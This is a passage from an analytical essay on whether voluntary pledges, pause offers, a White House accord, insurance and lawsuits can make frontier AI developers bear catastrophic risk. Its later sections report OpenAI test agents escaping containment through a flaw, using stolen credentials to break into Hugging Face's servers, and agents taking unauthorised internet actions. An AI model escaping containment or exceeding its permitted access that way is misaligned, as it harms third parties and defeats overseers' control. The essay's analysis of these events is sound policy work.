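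Neither promise covers the dangerous case in the racing models, in which a close competitor is careless. Anthropic made clear in April that it may still pause in that case, but it has not promised to. A single careless rival can therefore release Anthropic from its promise, much as one player who chose low effort could undo the others' care in the weakest-link experiments.

One of the three reasons Anthropic (2026) gives for the change is that it had found it hard to tell when a model had crossed a threshold. For example, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but it couldn't show from those tests that the risk was high. It supported a longer laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

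Anthropic had also hoped that governments would act as the danger became clearer, but they had moved slowly. It feared, too, that a company acting alone could not provide the strongest safeguards. It cites a report by RAND, a research organisation, which found that nobody can yet protect a model against the most capable state hackers, and that doing so will probably require help from national security agencies. If that is right, even a developer willing to spend any amount could not buy this protection under a minimal state.

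Anthropic also argues in the policy that if one developer paused while the others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. This is plausible, but it also suits a company that wants to keep selling its models. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, one laboratory that slowed down alone still reduced the chance of catastrophe. Anthropic also acknowledged that the situation it feared had not yet arisen, so it gave up the promise before the promise had required it to pause.

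The earlier policy had some effect. To comply with it, Anthropic built filters that block requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and activated them along with other safeguards in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months of the first version of Anthropic's. Anthropic describes the cost of its safeguards as reasonable. It kept its promise while compliance was manageable, then changed it when it expected the next steps to be much harder.

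In *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026), Sabina Nong, who led evidence collection for the 2026 index, says that OpenAI also attached similar conditions to its commitments, and that Google DeepMind and Meta entirely dropped their promises to pause.

A law can make voluntary promises harder to break. California requires large developers to publish a framework and can fine them up to $1 million per violation. But the fine is small compared with the cost of a frontier model, and a company can avoid it by rewriting its framework first. The law also gives companies a reason to promise less or to word their promises more vaguely.

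### What an outside reviewer could find

Anthropic's new policy relies more on openness. The company must publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and must sometimes let outsiders with no financial interest in Anthropic review it. The reviewers see a nearly complete version and can publish their criticisms, as long as they don't reveal confidential information. But the chief executive and the company's safety officer decide whether to go ahead with a model. The board must also approve the report if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the danger that other companies' models already pose.

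METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the part of Anthropic's February report about AI systems that do AI research. It objected in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) that the argument missed the important possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of it without people.

Anthropic published its next report in August. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) adds that Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence, because its models had become too good for its best tests to measure. The company also disclosed that it had overlooked for 11 months a gap in its filters for chemical and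 biological weapons, which shows that a company that writes its own risk report does not always hide its mistakes.

Anthropic already found the risk from automated research hard to judge in February. In its policy change log, Anthropic (2026) reported that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold then in force, but that it was getting harder to rule out that the model had, and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. Outside reviewers are most useful in cases like this, where tests cannot settle the question.

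In its updated review, METR allowed for changes it expected Anthropic to make to the February report and still found a gap in the argument. This is good evidence that private reviewers can notice problems that a company misses in its own report. But they depend on the company's cooperation. Anthropic selects its reviewers and may remove trade secrets and other sensitive details from the public version of a report, so readers may have to take part of a review on trust.

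METR also could not make Anthropic act on its findings. Under version 3.0, reaching the threshold for automated research commits the company to more security research, closer monitoring of its own AI development, and more tests of whether its models have dangerous goals. The company does not have to pause unless one of the two situations above applies. Unlike INPO, METR has no insurer or regulator behind it and can only appeal to the public.

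OpenAI faced a similar test after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that several outside experts thought the incident might have crossed the "critical" level in OpenAI's safety policy, at which the company had promised to pause development until it had better controls. OpenAI did not confirm whether the incident had crossed that level, but it shut down and encrypted the unreleased model involved. Its head, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the company to pause its own training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. A developer can therefore stop voluntarily after a frightening accident, but OpenAI chose how much to stop and for how long, and outsiders could not tell whether it had kept its promise.

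### Offers to stop if everyone else does

Several developers now favour a pause that their rivals would also join. In 2023, the Future of Life Institute called on all laboratories in an open letter to pause training for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no laboratory paused. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains that no laboratory could be confident that the others would follow.

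Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has said he would support a pause if everyone joined it. In June 2026 Anthropic went further and wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing down at about the same time.

A proposal from May 2026 sought a pause that would not require companies to agree. Individual researchers would pledge to stop work on making AI more capable for a set number of months, but only if enough researchers at the leading laboratories made the same pledge. A website would publish the number of signatures at each laboratory without naming the laboratory. The proposal followed the example of biologists who decided to stop work on "mirror life", organisms built from mirror images of the usual molecules, because they could not rule out a catastrophe. AI researchers who stopped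 work would risk losing their jobs, and some could also lose their visas. The proposal did not specify how many would have to sign or how long they would stop.

In late July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and political tools for slowing down later, but did not ask any company to slow down immediately.

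The signatories disagreed about what should happen next. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that one Google employee thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred a plan to a panicked reaction in a crisis. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted the laboratories to design a mechanism voluntarily before the government stepped in.

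None of these is a true assurance contract:

| Offer | What triggers it | Who would be bound | How others could check | Penalty for breaking it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis's remarks | Everyone else joins | Nobody yet | Not specified | None |
| Researchers' pledge | Enough signatures, number not settled | Individual researchers | A public count of signatures, but no inspection of their work | None |
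| Anthropic's statement | Others at or near the frontier verifiably slow down | Nobody yet, since it is only what the company expects to do | It requires verification but does not provide it | None |
| "Pacing the Frontier" | None | Nobody | It asks for tools to be developed | None |
| A true assurance contract | A fixed list or number of signatures | Every signatory, from the same moment | An inspector named in the contract | Damages or a lost deposit |

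An assurance contract works because everyone knows when it becomes binding. Nobody has settled which companies must join a pause or who decides whether they have stopped, so every developer could sincerely make an offer like Anthropic's without a pause ever starting. Anthropic acknowledges that a credible pause would need a trigger, a condition for ending it, and someone to adjudicate.

The offers are also easy to make while nobody can meet their conditions. Support for the outside inspection that any pause would need is a better test of a company's sincerity. Anthropic has committed to outside review of some of its risk reports, which counts in its favour. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, Alex Bores, a New York legislator and critic of the industry, points to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits in several states.

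Many people inside the companies asked the government for help instead of first drafting an agreement among themselves. But the government was also waiting for others to act. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that America could not pause because China would not.

The record so far is mainly evidence against relying on promises that no state enforces. It is much weaker evidence about whether a minimal state could provide AI safety, because developers have not announced any contract to pause that a court could enforce.

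### Why a pact might be illegal

Competition law may be one reason AI developers haven't kept their voluntary promises. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms, but they condemn some kinds of agreement without considering any justification, including agreements between competitors to limit what they produce. Felstead, who researches competition law, warns that a coordinated pause could look like this kind of agreement, because rivals would be agreeing not to develop and release products.

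Even if a court considered the companies' reasons, it might not accept safety as a valid one. An association of American engineers once banned its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that such competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Felstead thinks a court might treat AI more leniently, since a catastrophe would harm people who had never bought anything from the companies.

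But a company would have to risk years of litigation to find out. Courts can award triple damages in such cases, so if customers proved that a pause had cost them $10 billion, the companies could owe $30 billion. Even if the federal government promised not to sue, customers and state attorneys general still could.

The legal risk depends on how the companies arrange the pause. Felstead applies the law to the versions that Alaga and Schuett proposed. A company that pauses by itself faces little risk because it has not agreed to anything. A formal agreement between rivals carries the most risk. Separate contracts with a shared auditor are easier to defend, but they would still let one company's failed test stop another company's work. Inspections and penalties make a pause more credible, but they make it easier to prove that competitors had an agreement.

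In this case the state may be preventing private protection instead of supplying it. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission are already reviewing their guidance on cooperation between competitors, and Felstead suggests that they explain when they would weigh the benefits of a pause. Congress could solve the problem more completely by requiring developers to stop at certain thresholds, because developers would not be conspiring if they stopped to obey a law. He opposes a general exemption because companies could use it to hide ordinary collusion.

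Antitrust law can't fully explain why the offers are so vague, though, because a company could propose a trigger, an inspector and a penalty to the governments whose help it wants without agreeing on anything with its rivals.

### The White House accord

The American government responded with another set of voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an accord on "Super Intelligence", his administration's new name for AI, with executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, Google, xAI and Meta. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that each company should have:

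- Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and in use.
- An internal team that checks whether these controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator that also checks the controls.
- A committee of independent directors that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

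These layers would fill some of the gaps the earlier studies found. Seven of the 12 frameworks that Stelling and colleagues examined scored zero on internal audit, and the reviewers for the 2026 index found almost no truly independent review of companies' safety tests. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

But the accord has no penalties and creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Its four layers cover checks on a company's controls but don't include a level of danger at which the company must stop. Only six companies signed, none of them Chinese. Because the accord is not a law, it also doesn't give companies the protection from antitrust claims that Felstead expects from a legal duty to pause.

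The accord is a weak form of state-backed private supply. The government brought the companies together, but private teams and auditors will do the work. The companies have some reason to keep their promises, since the text says its measures may one day become law and several bills are already before Congress. The threat of legislation would be stronger if the president did not oppose new rules.

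The chemical industry's experience with outside certifiers suggests that the standards the signatories set will matter more than the audits. An auditor could approve an AI company that follows all its own procedures while training a model that nobody knows how to control. The usefulness of audits will therefore depend largely on whether the standards limit what companies may build and release, or only require them to have procedures.

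## Whether insurers and courts can make developers bear a catastrophe

An insurer has a better reason than an auditor to care whether its safety standards work, because it pays when they fail. This incentive has led insurers to make several dangerous technologies safer. But they have usually either refused to cover the largest losses or passed them on to governments.

### Boilers and fires

Steam boilers often exploded in the nineteenth century. One explosion, on the steamboat *Sultana* in 1865, killed more than a thousand people. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company opened in Connecticut the next year. It sold insurance together with regular inspections. Its inspectors could learn from thousands of boilers, while a factory owner knew only a few. They could also check for danger directly, by looking for corrosion or testing a safety valve.

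Governments later made such checks compulsory. Massachusetts wrote boiler rules after an explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton killed 58 people in 1905, and many American states now accept inspections by insurers' staff as proof that a boiler complies with the law.

Fire insurers went further and wrote safety rules for whole cities. According to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a 2026 paper from the American think tank CSIS, fire underwriters founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896. Its model codes are binding only where a state or city adopts them. Most states and cities do, partly because insurers grade how strictly each community enforces its codes and base their prices on the grade. Fire insurers also paid for the laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories, which the engineer William Merrill opened in 1894 to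 test electrical equipment.

Insurers have often shared the cost of such work, as the London companies did with their fire brigade. American car insurers jointly founded the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in 1959, and its published crash tests help drivers whichever company insures them.

These are probably examples of a net regulatory effect, although better engineering also made boilers and buildings safer. Accidents were frequent enough for insurers to learn which precautions worked, and most were small enough for them to pay for. The exceptions were fires that burned whole cities. The Chicago fire of 1871 bankrupted dozens of insurers, so many policyholders had to bear losses they had insured against.

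### Nuclear accidents

An accident at a nuclear plant could cost far more than a boiler explosion, and American utilities largely refused to build reactors without affordable insurance. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required them to carry insurance and promised government money for losses above the insured amount. Insurers pooled their capital to provide the coverage, and the pool is now called American Nuclear Insurers.

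Congress later shifted most of the government's share to the industry. In 2024 the pool covered about $500 million per site. If an accident cost more, the owners of all American reactors would owe up to about $166 million per reactor, bringing the total to roughly $16 billion. This is close to Friedman's proposal that AI developers pay for each other's catastrophes. The industry owes nothing above that total under the act, and Congress would have to decide whether taxpayers or the victims bear the rest.

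The pool seems to have judged the danger well. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* cites a 1981 study that inferred from premiums that insurers expected one serious accident in about 400 years of running a reactor. A government-commissioned report had estimated one in 20,000 years. A later review of actual accidents found the insurers' estimate more accurate. The pool also inspects each site and charges more for worse ones, and its ratings broadly agree with those of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and INPO.

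But the pool has barely raised its inflation-adjusted maximum cover since 1957, so its stake in preventing a very large accident remains small. The industry's mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, gives utilities another reason to be careful. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) notes that the insurer's members must belong to INPO.

Japanese law made TEPCO, the owner of the Fukushima nuclear plant, liable without limit for damage from a nuclear accident, whether or not it was at fault, but required only ¥120 billion of financial cover. After the 2011 accident, compensation came to more than ¥10 trillion, over 80 times as much. Victims had a claim to full compensation, but TEPCO could not pay them without the state. The government lent it the money, took control of the company and made other nuclear utilities contribute.

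### Terrorism and cyber attacks

Before the September 11 attacks, American insurers usually included terrorism cover in standard commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks caused about $80 billion of damage, of which insurers covered $32.5 billion. Insurers then excluded terrorism or raised their prices. At Chicago's O'Hare Airport, each dollar of cover became more than 275 times as expensive.

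Congress responded in 2002 with a law that requires insurers to offer terrorism cover and provides federal money for large losses. Suppose an insurer that collects $1 billion a year in the relevant premiums faces $5 billion of claims after an attack. Under terms in force since 2020, it pays the first $200 million and a fifth of the rest, or $1.16 billion. The government pays the other $3.84 billion and can recover some of it through a surcharge on policyholders. The law keeps terrorism insurance available but does little to prevent attacks, because a building's insurer can't stop a terrorist plot.

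Congress also limited the airlines' liability for the attacks to the insurance they carried. It set up a public fund that paid about $7 billion to victims and their families, who had to give up their right to sue the airlines. If legislators thought the economy or the army depended on an AI developer, they might similarly protect it after a catastrophe. A developer that expects such protection has less reason to fear the courts.

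*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* concludes that how well insurers price a rare danger depends on whether they have thought of it. Life insurers had planned for pandemics and coped with Covid-19. Business-interruption insurers had not foreseen long lockdowns and lost heavily. Insurers might also misprice the risk from AI, because a catastrophe might take a form that no underwriter has considered.

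Cyber insurance is the nearest precedent for AI, since both concern software that changes quickly and is hard for outsiders to inspect. The 2017 NotPetya attack cost insurers about $3 billion. The White House put the total damage at more than $10 billion, so the companies that were hit bore most of it. Cyber insurers still paid out only 32.4 per cent of their premiums in claims that year.

But they did not make their customers much more secure. According to CSIS, a 2025 study by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff found that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover instead of demanding better security. They set shallow requirements and enforced them unevenly. They also routinely reimbursed customers for ransoms, which arguably helped to finance more attacks. CSIS adds that cyber insurers never gained a way to check their customers' defences from the inside, as boiler inspectors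 could. Insurers can therefore profit steadily from covering a risk without reducing it.

| Danger | What insurers did to reduce it | Who bears the largest losses | Sense of "without the state" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boiler explosions | Regular inspections | Mostly insurers, for damage to property | Minimal state at first, then state-backed supply |
| Fires | Building codes and product tests | Policyholders, if a great fire bankrupts their insurers | Minimal state at first, then state-backed supply |
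| Nuclear accidents | Inspections and higher prices for worse plants | Taxpayers and victims, above about $16 billion | State-backed supply |
| Terrorism | Very little | Taxpayers and policyholders | State-backed supply |
| Cyber attacks | Security requirements, unevenly enforced | The companies attacked | Mostly minimal state |

### What insurers will cover

Insurers began to exclude AI from their coverage before it had caused them a very large loss. Most business policies were written without AI in mind, and people in the industry generally agree that they cover it. Since 1 January 2026, American insurers have been able to add a standard clause that excludes generative AI from general liability policies. CSIS reports that more than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026 and that state regulators had approved over 80 per cent of such requests by April. W. R. Berkley proposed to exclude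 any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Other insurers may never use the exclusions. AIG, for example, obtained permission but said it had no plans to apply them.

Refusing to insure a dangerous activity can stop it, but only if somebody requires the insurance. In 2012 the United States and its allies cut off insurance for tankers carrying Iranian oil, and Iran's exports plunged because nearly all major oil ports turn away uninsured ships. AI developers face no similar requirement and can train models uninsured, so exclusions put more pressure on the businesses that use AI than on the companies that build it.

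A few specialists do sell AI cover. Their limits are about $25 million to $50 million per customer, and the highest belongs to Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, compared 55 threats from AI with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Three people independently judged each of the 1,430 combinations from public material, mainly insurers' own descriptions and filings:

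| Position on the threat | Combinations | Share of those with a position |
|---|---|---|
| Expressly covered | 243 | 53% |
| Unclear, so it depends on the policy's wording | 127 | 28% |
| Expressly excluded | 91 | 20% |
| No public position, or not relevant | 969 | – |

The figures probably overstate how much cover exists, because a brochure can describe more cover than the contract provides. Insurers also do not concentrate on the threats that cause the most trouble. Leung and colleagues report that seven products covered the gradual decline of a model's accuracy, although a related study of more than 3,000 incidents found no cases of it. Only three covered deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent problem.

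For a catastrophe, the most important gap in coverage is for a fault in one widely used model that harms thousands of businesses at once. Some policies might pay an individual customer's claim, but none of the 26 products was designed to cover the combined losses.

### Why AI is hard to insure

Insurers judge whether a risk is insurable using criteria that Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, set out in 1982. The Geneva Association, the industry's research body, applied nine of them to generative AI in 2025. It found that AI clearly failed three, had problems with five and met one.

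One problem for insurers is that nobody can bound the maximum possible loss. Another is that customers know much more than the insurer about how they use AI, so the insurer cannot easily limit moral hazard, and the riskiest customers are the keenest to buy cover. A third concerns the size or frequency of losses, though CSIS is inconsistent about which. Its examples show how widely the size can vary. Air Canada had to pay a customer 812 Canadian dollars because of its chatbot's mistake, while Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case.

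Leung and colleagues put more weight on whether losses are independent. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses, each with a 1 per cent chance of losing $10 million this year. If the losses are independent, the insurer expects ten claims, or $100 million, and the chance of more than 20 claims in a year is below 1 in 500, so it can manage with about $200 million in reserve. If all the businesses use the same model and fail together, the average loss is still $100 million a year, but the insurer must be ready to pay $10 billion.

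Holding that much money is expensive. If investors want a 10 per cent return on the reserve, each business must pay about $120,000 a year in the first case and $1.1 million in the second, although its own risk is the same. In a Geneva Association survey of companies that buy insurance, more than two-thirds said they would pay at least 10 per cent extra for AI cover, but few are likely to pay nine times as much.

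Better information would solve part of the problem. CSIS proposes a national database of AI incidents, modelled on the one for aviation, and licensed organisations that check how companies manage AI. The database would already have near misses to record. Britain's AI Security Institute reported in August 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic models had taken unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 safety-test runs. But even with better data, many policyholders could still suffer losses at once, so CSIS also wants Congress to prepare a federal backstop for the largest losses.

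The AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio has called for compulsory insurance like that for nuclear plants. CSIS replies that reactors are few, stay in one place and answer to one regulator, whereas a faulty AI model could cause losses in thousands of businesses across many industries. This objection is strong for faults in products already on sale, but weaker for an accident during training or testing, which would start in one of a few known companies, much as a nuclear accident starts at a known plant.

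A public backstop can also encourage risk if the government charges too little for it. China treats insurance as a way to speed up the adoption of AI. In March 2026, four government bodies issued guidelines for special insurance products and reserves for AI and other favoured technologies. Such cover may help companies grow without making them more careful.

### How much developers could pay

OpenAI had reportedly obtained up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks by October 2025. That is a fifth of what Anthropic agreed to pay in its copyright case, which it is paying from its own funds. In the earlier example of a $1 trillion disaster, each of these sums would pay for very little:

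| Source of money | Amount | Share of a $1 trillion loss |
|---|---|---|
| The largest specialist AI policy | $50 million | 0.005% |
| OpenAI's reported cover | $300 million | 0.03% |
| American nuclear operators' combined cover | About $16 billion | 1.6% |
| Trout's ceiling for one company's commercial cover | $20 billion | 2% |
| Spare capital of all American property and casualty insurers | About $1.1 trillion | 110% |

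The last row shows why no insurer will sell enough cover. A single disaster of this size would use up almost all the capital that backs insurance on Americans' homes, cars and businesses. Even the $20 billion ceiling comes from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which insurers have studied for decades. OpenAI's reported cover is less than a sixtieth of that ceiling.

Developers can cover larger losses with their own money. Trout concluded in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that the largest technology companies could pay $20 billion, but he was unsure whether OpenAI and Anthropic could. In 2025, investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion and Anthropic at about $60 billion. He thought xAI was in a better position because of Elon Musk's wealth.

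All three companies have since become richer. In February 2026 Anthropic raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion, OpenAI announced $110 billion of new investment, and xAI merged with Musk's much larger company SpaceX. Each could probably now pay $20 billion, though smaller developers such as Mistral, which investors valued at about €12 billion in September 2025, could not. This supports Trout's view that being judgment-proof is not the main problem at the leading companies for losses of this size.

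But a developer could not pay out its full valuation to victims. OpenAI and Anthropic raise money largely to spend on computing, and their shares would fall sharply after a disaster, just when they needed to sell more to pay claims. A company valued at $380 billion might be worth very little once its model had caused $1 trillion of damage. Even its full value before the disaster would cover only 38 per cent of the loss.

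### California's case against OpenAI

Courts already make developers pay for some harms, as in Anthropic's settlement. OpenAI also faces suits from at least eight states which allege that ChatGPT gave dangerous advice or encouraged people to harm themselves or others. Florida filed one of these in June 2026, and its Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* describes it as the first by any state. The alleged victims in such cases are identifiable people whose injuries have already happened. A near miss is harder for courts to deal with, because the danger was much greater than the damage.

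The break-in at Hugging Face in July was one such case. OpenAI was testing how well experimental models could hack with their safeguards turned off. AI agents running on the models found a previously unknown flaw in the system meant to contain them, reached the internet, and used stolen credentials to enter Hugging Face's servers, apparently looking for material about their test. CSIS reports that the agents touched no customer data. Hugging Face asked OpenAI for a full record of what the agents had done and $100 million worth of computing power for public defences against such attacks. OpenAI had not agreed when CSIS wrote.

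Within weeks, fifteen state governments demanded an explanation from OpenAI, and Alabama issued a subpoena on 24 August. According to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026), OpenAI had said the week before that it would slow model development while it overhauled its research and training systems. Legal pressure may have contributed to that decision, but so may alarm inside the company and damage to its reputation.

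California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of agents took part in an attack lasting about two and a half days, and that OpenAI learned of it only when Hugging Face told the company. It also says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state argues that the attack was foreseeable, that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, and that the company's practices are a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that endangers a whole community.

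*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes OpenAI's spokesman, who replied that the suit appears to single the company out for a problem that every major laboratory has identified. He also pointed to the technical reports the company had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since July. If he is right that the problem is common, other laboratories also have reason to worry about the suit.

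California wants a judge to order safer practices, impose penalties and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices the state objects to. It is not seeking compensation for victims or the near-miss damages that Weil proposes. The penalties could be trivial or very large, depending on what the court counts as a violation. California's law on unfair business practices allows up to $2,500 per violation, which would come to up to $200,000 if the court counted 80 losses of control, or up to $2.5 billion if it counted a million people whom OpenAI had misled. Giving up profits may cost OpenAI little, since experimental models have no customers.

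Because a state brought the case, it is better evidence about what a state can do through its courts than about what private liability can do by itself. A company that suffers little damage in a near miss, like a victim of theft before England had professional police, has little reason to pay for a case that mostly protects other people. The courts of a minimal state might therefore hear few cases about the accidents that best predict a catastrophe.

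Other victims would face further obstacles. OpenAI's standard contract limits what it owes a business customer to the fees the customer paid over the previous 12 months, except for some intellectual property claims. That limit does not bind outsiders like Hugging Face, but they must still show that the developer is legally responsible. In Britain they must usually prove negligence, and nobody has settled what care an AI developer must take. The European Commission withdrew its proposed directive on AI liability in 2025, and victims in the EU still rely mostly on national laws, which vary.
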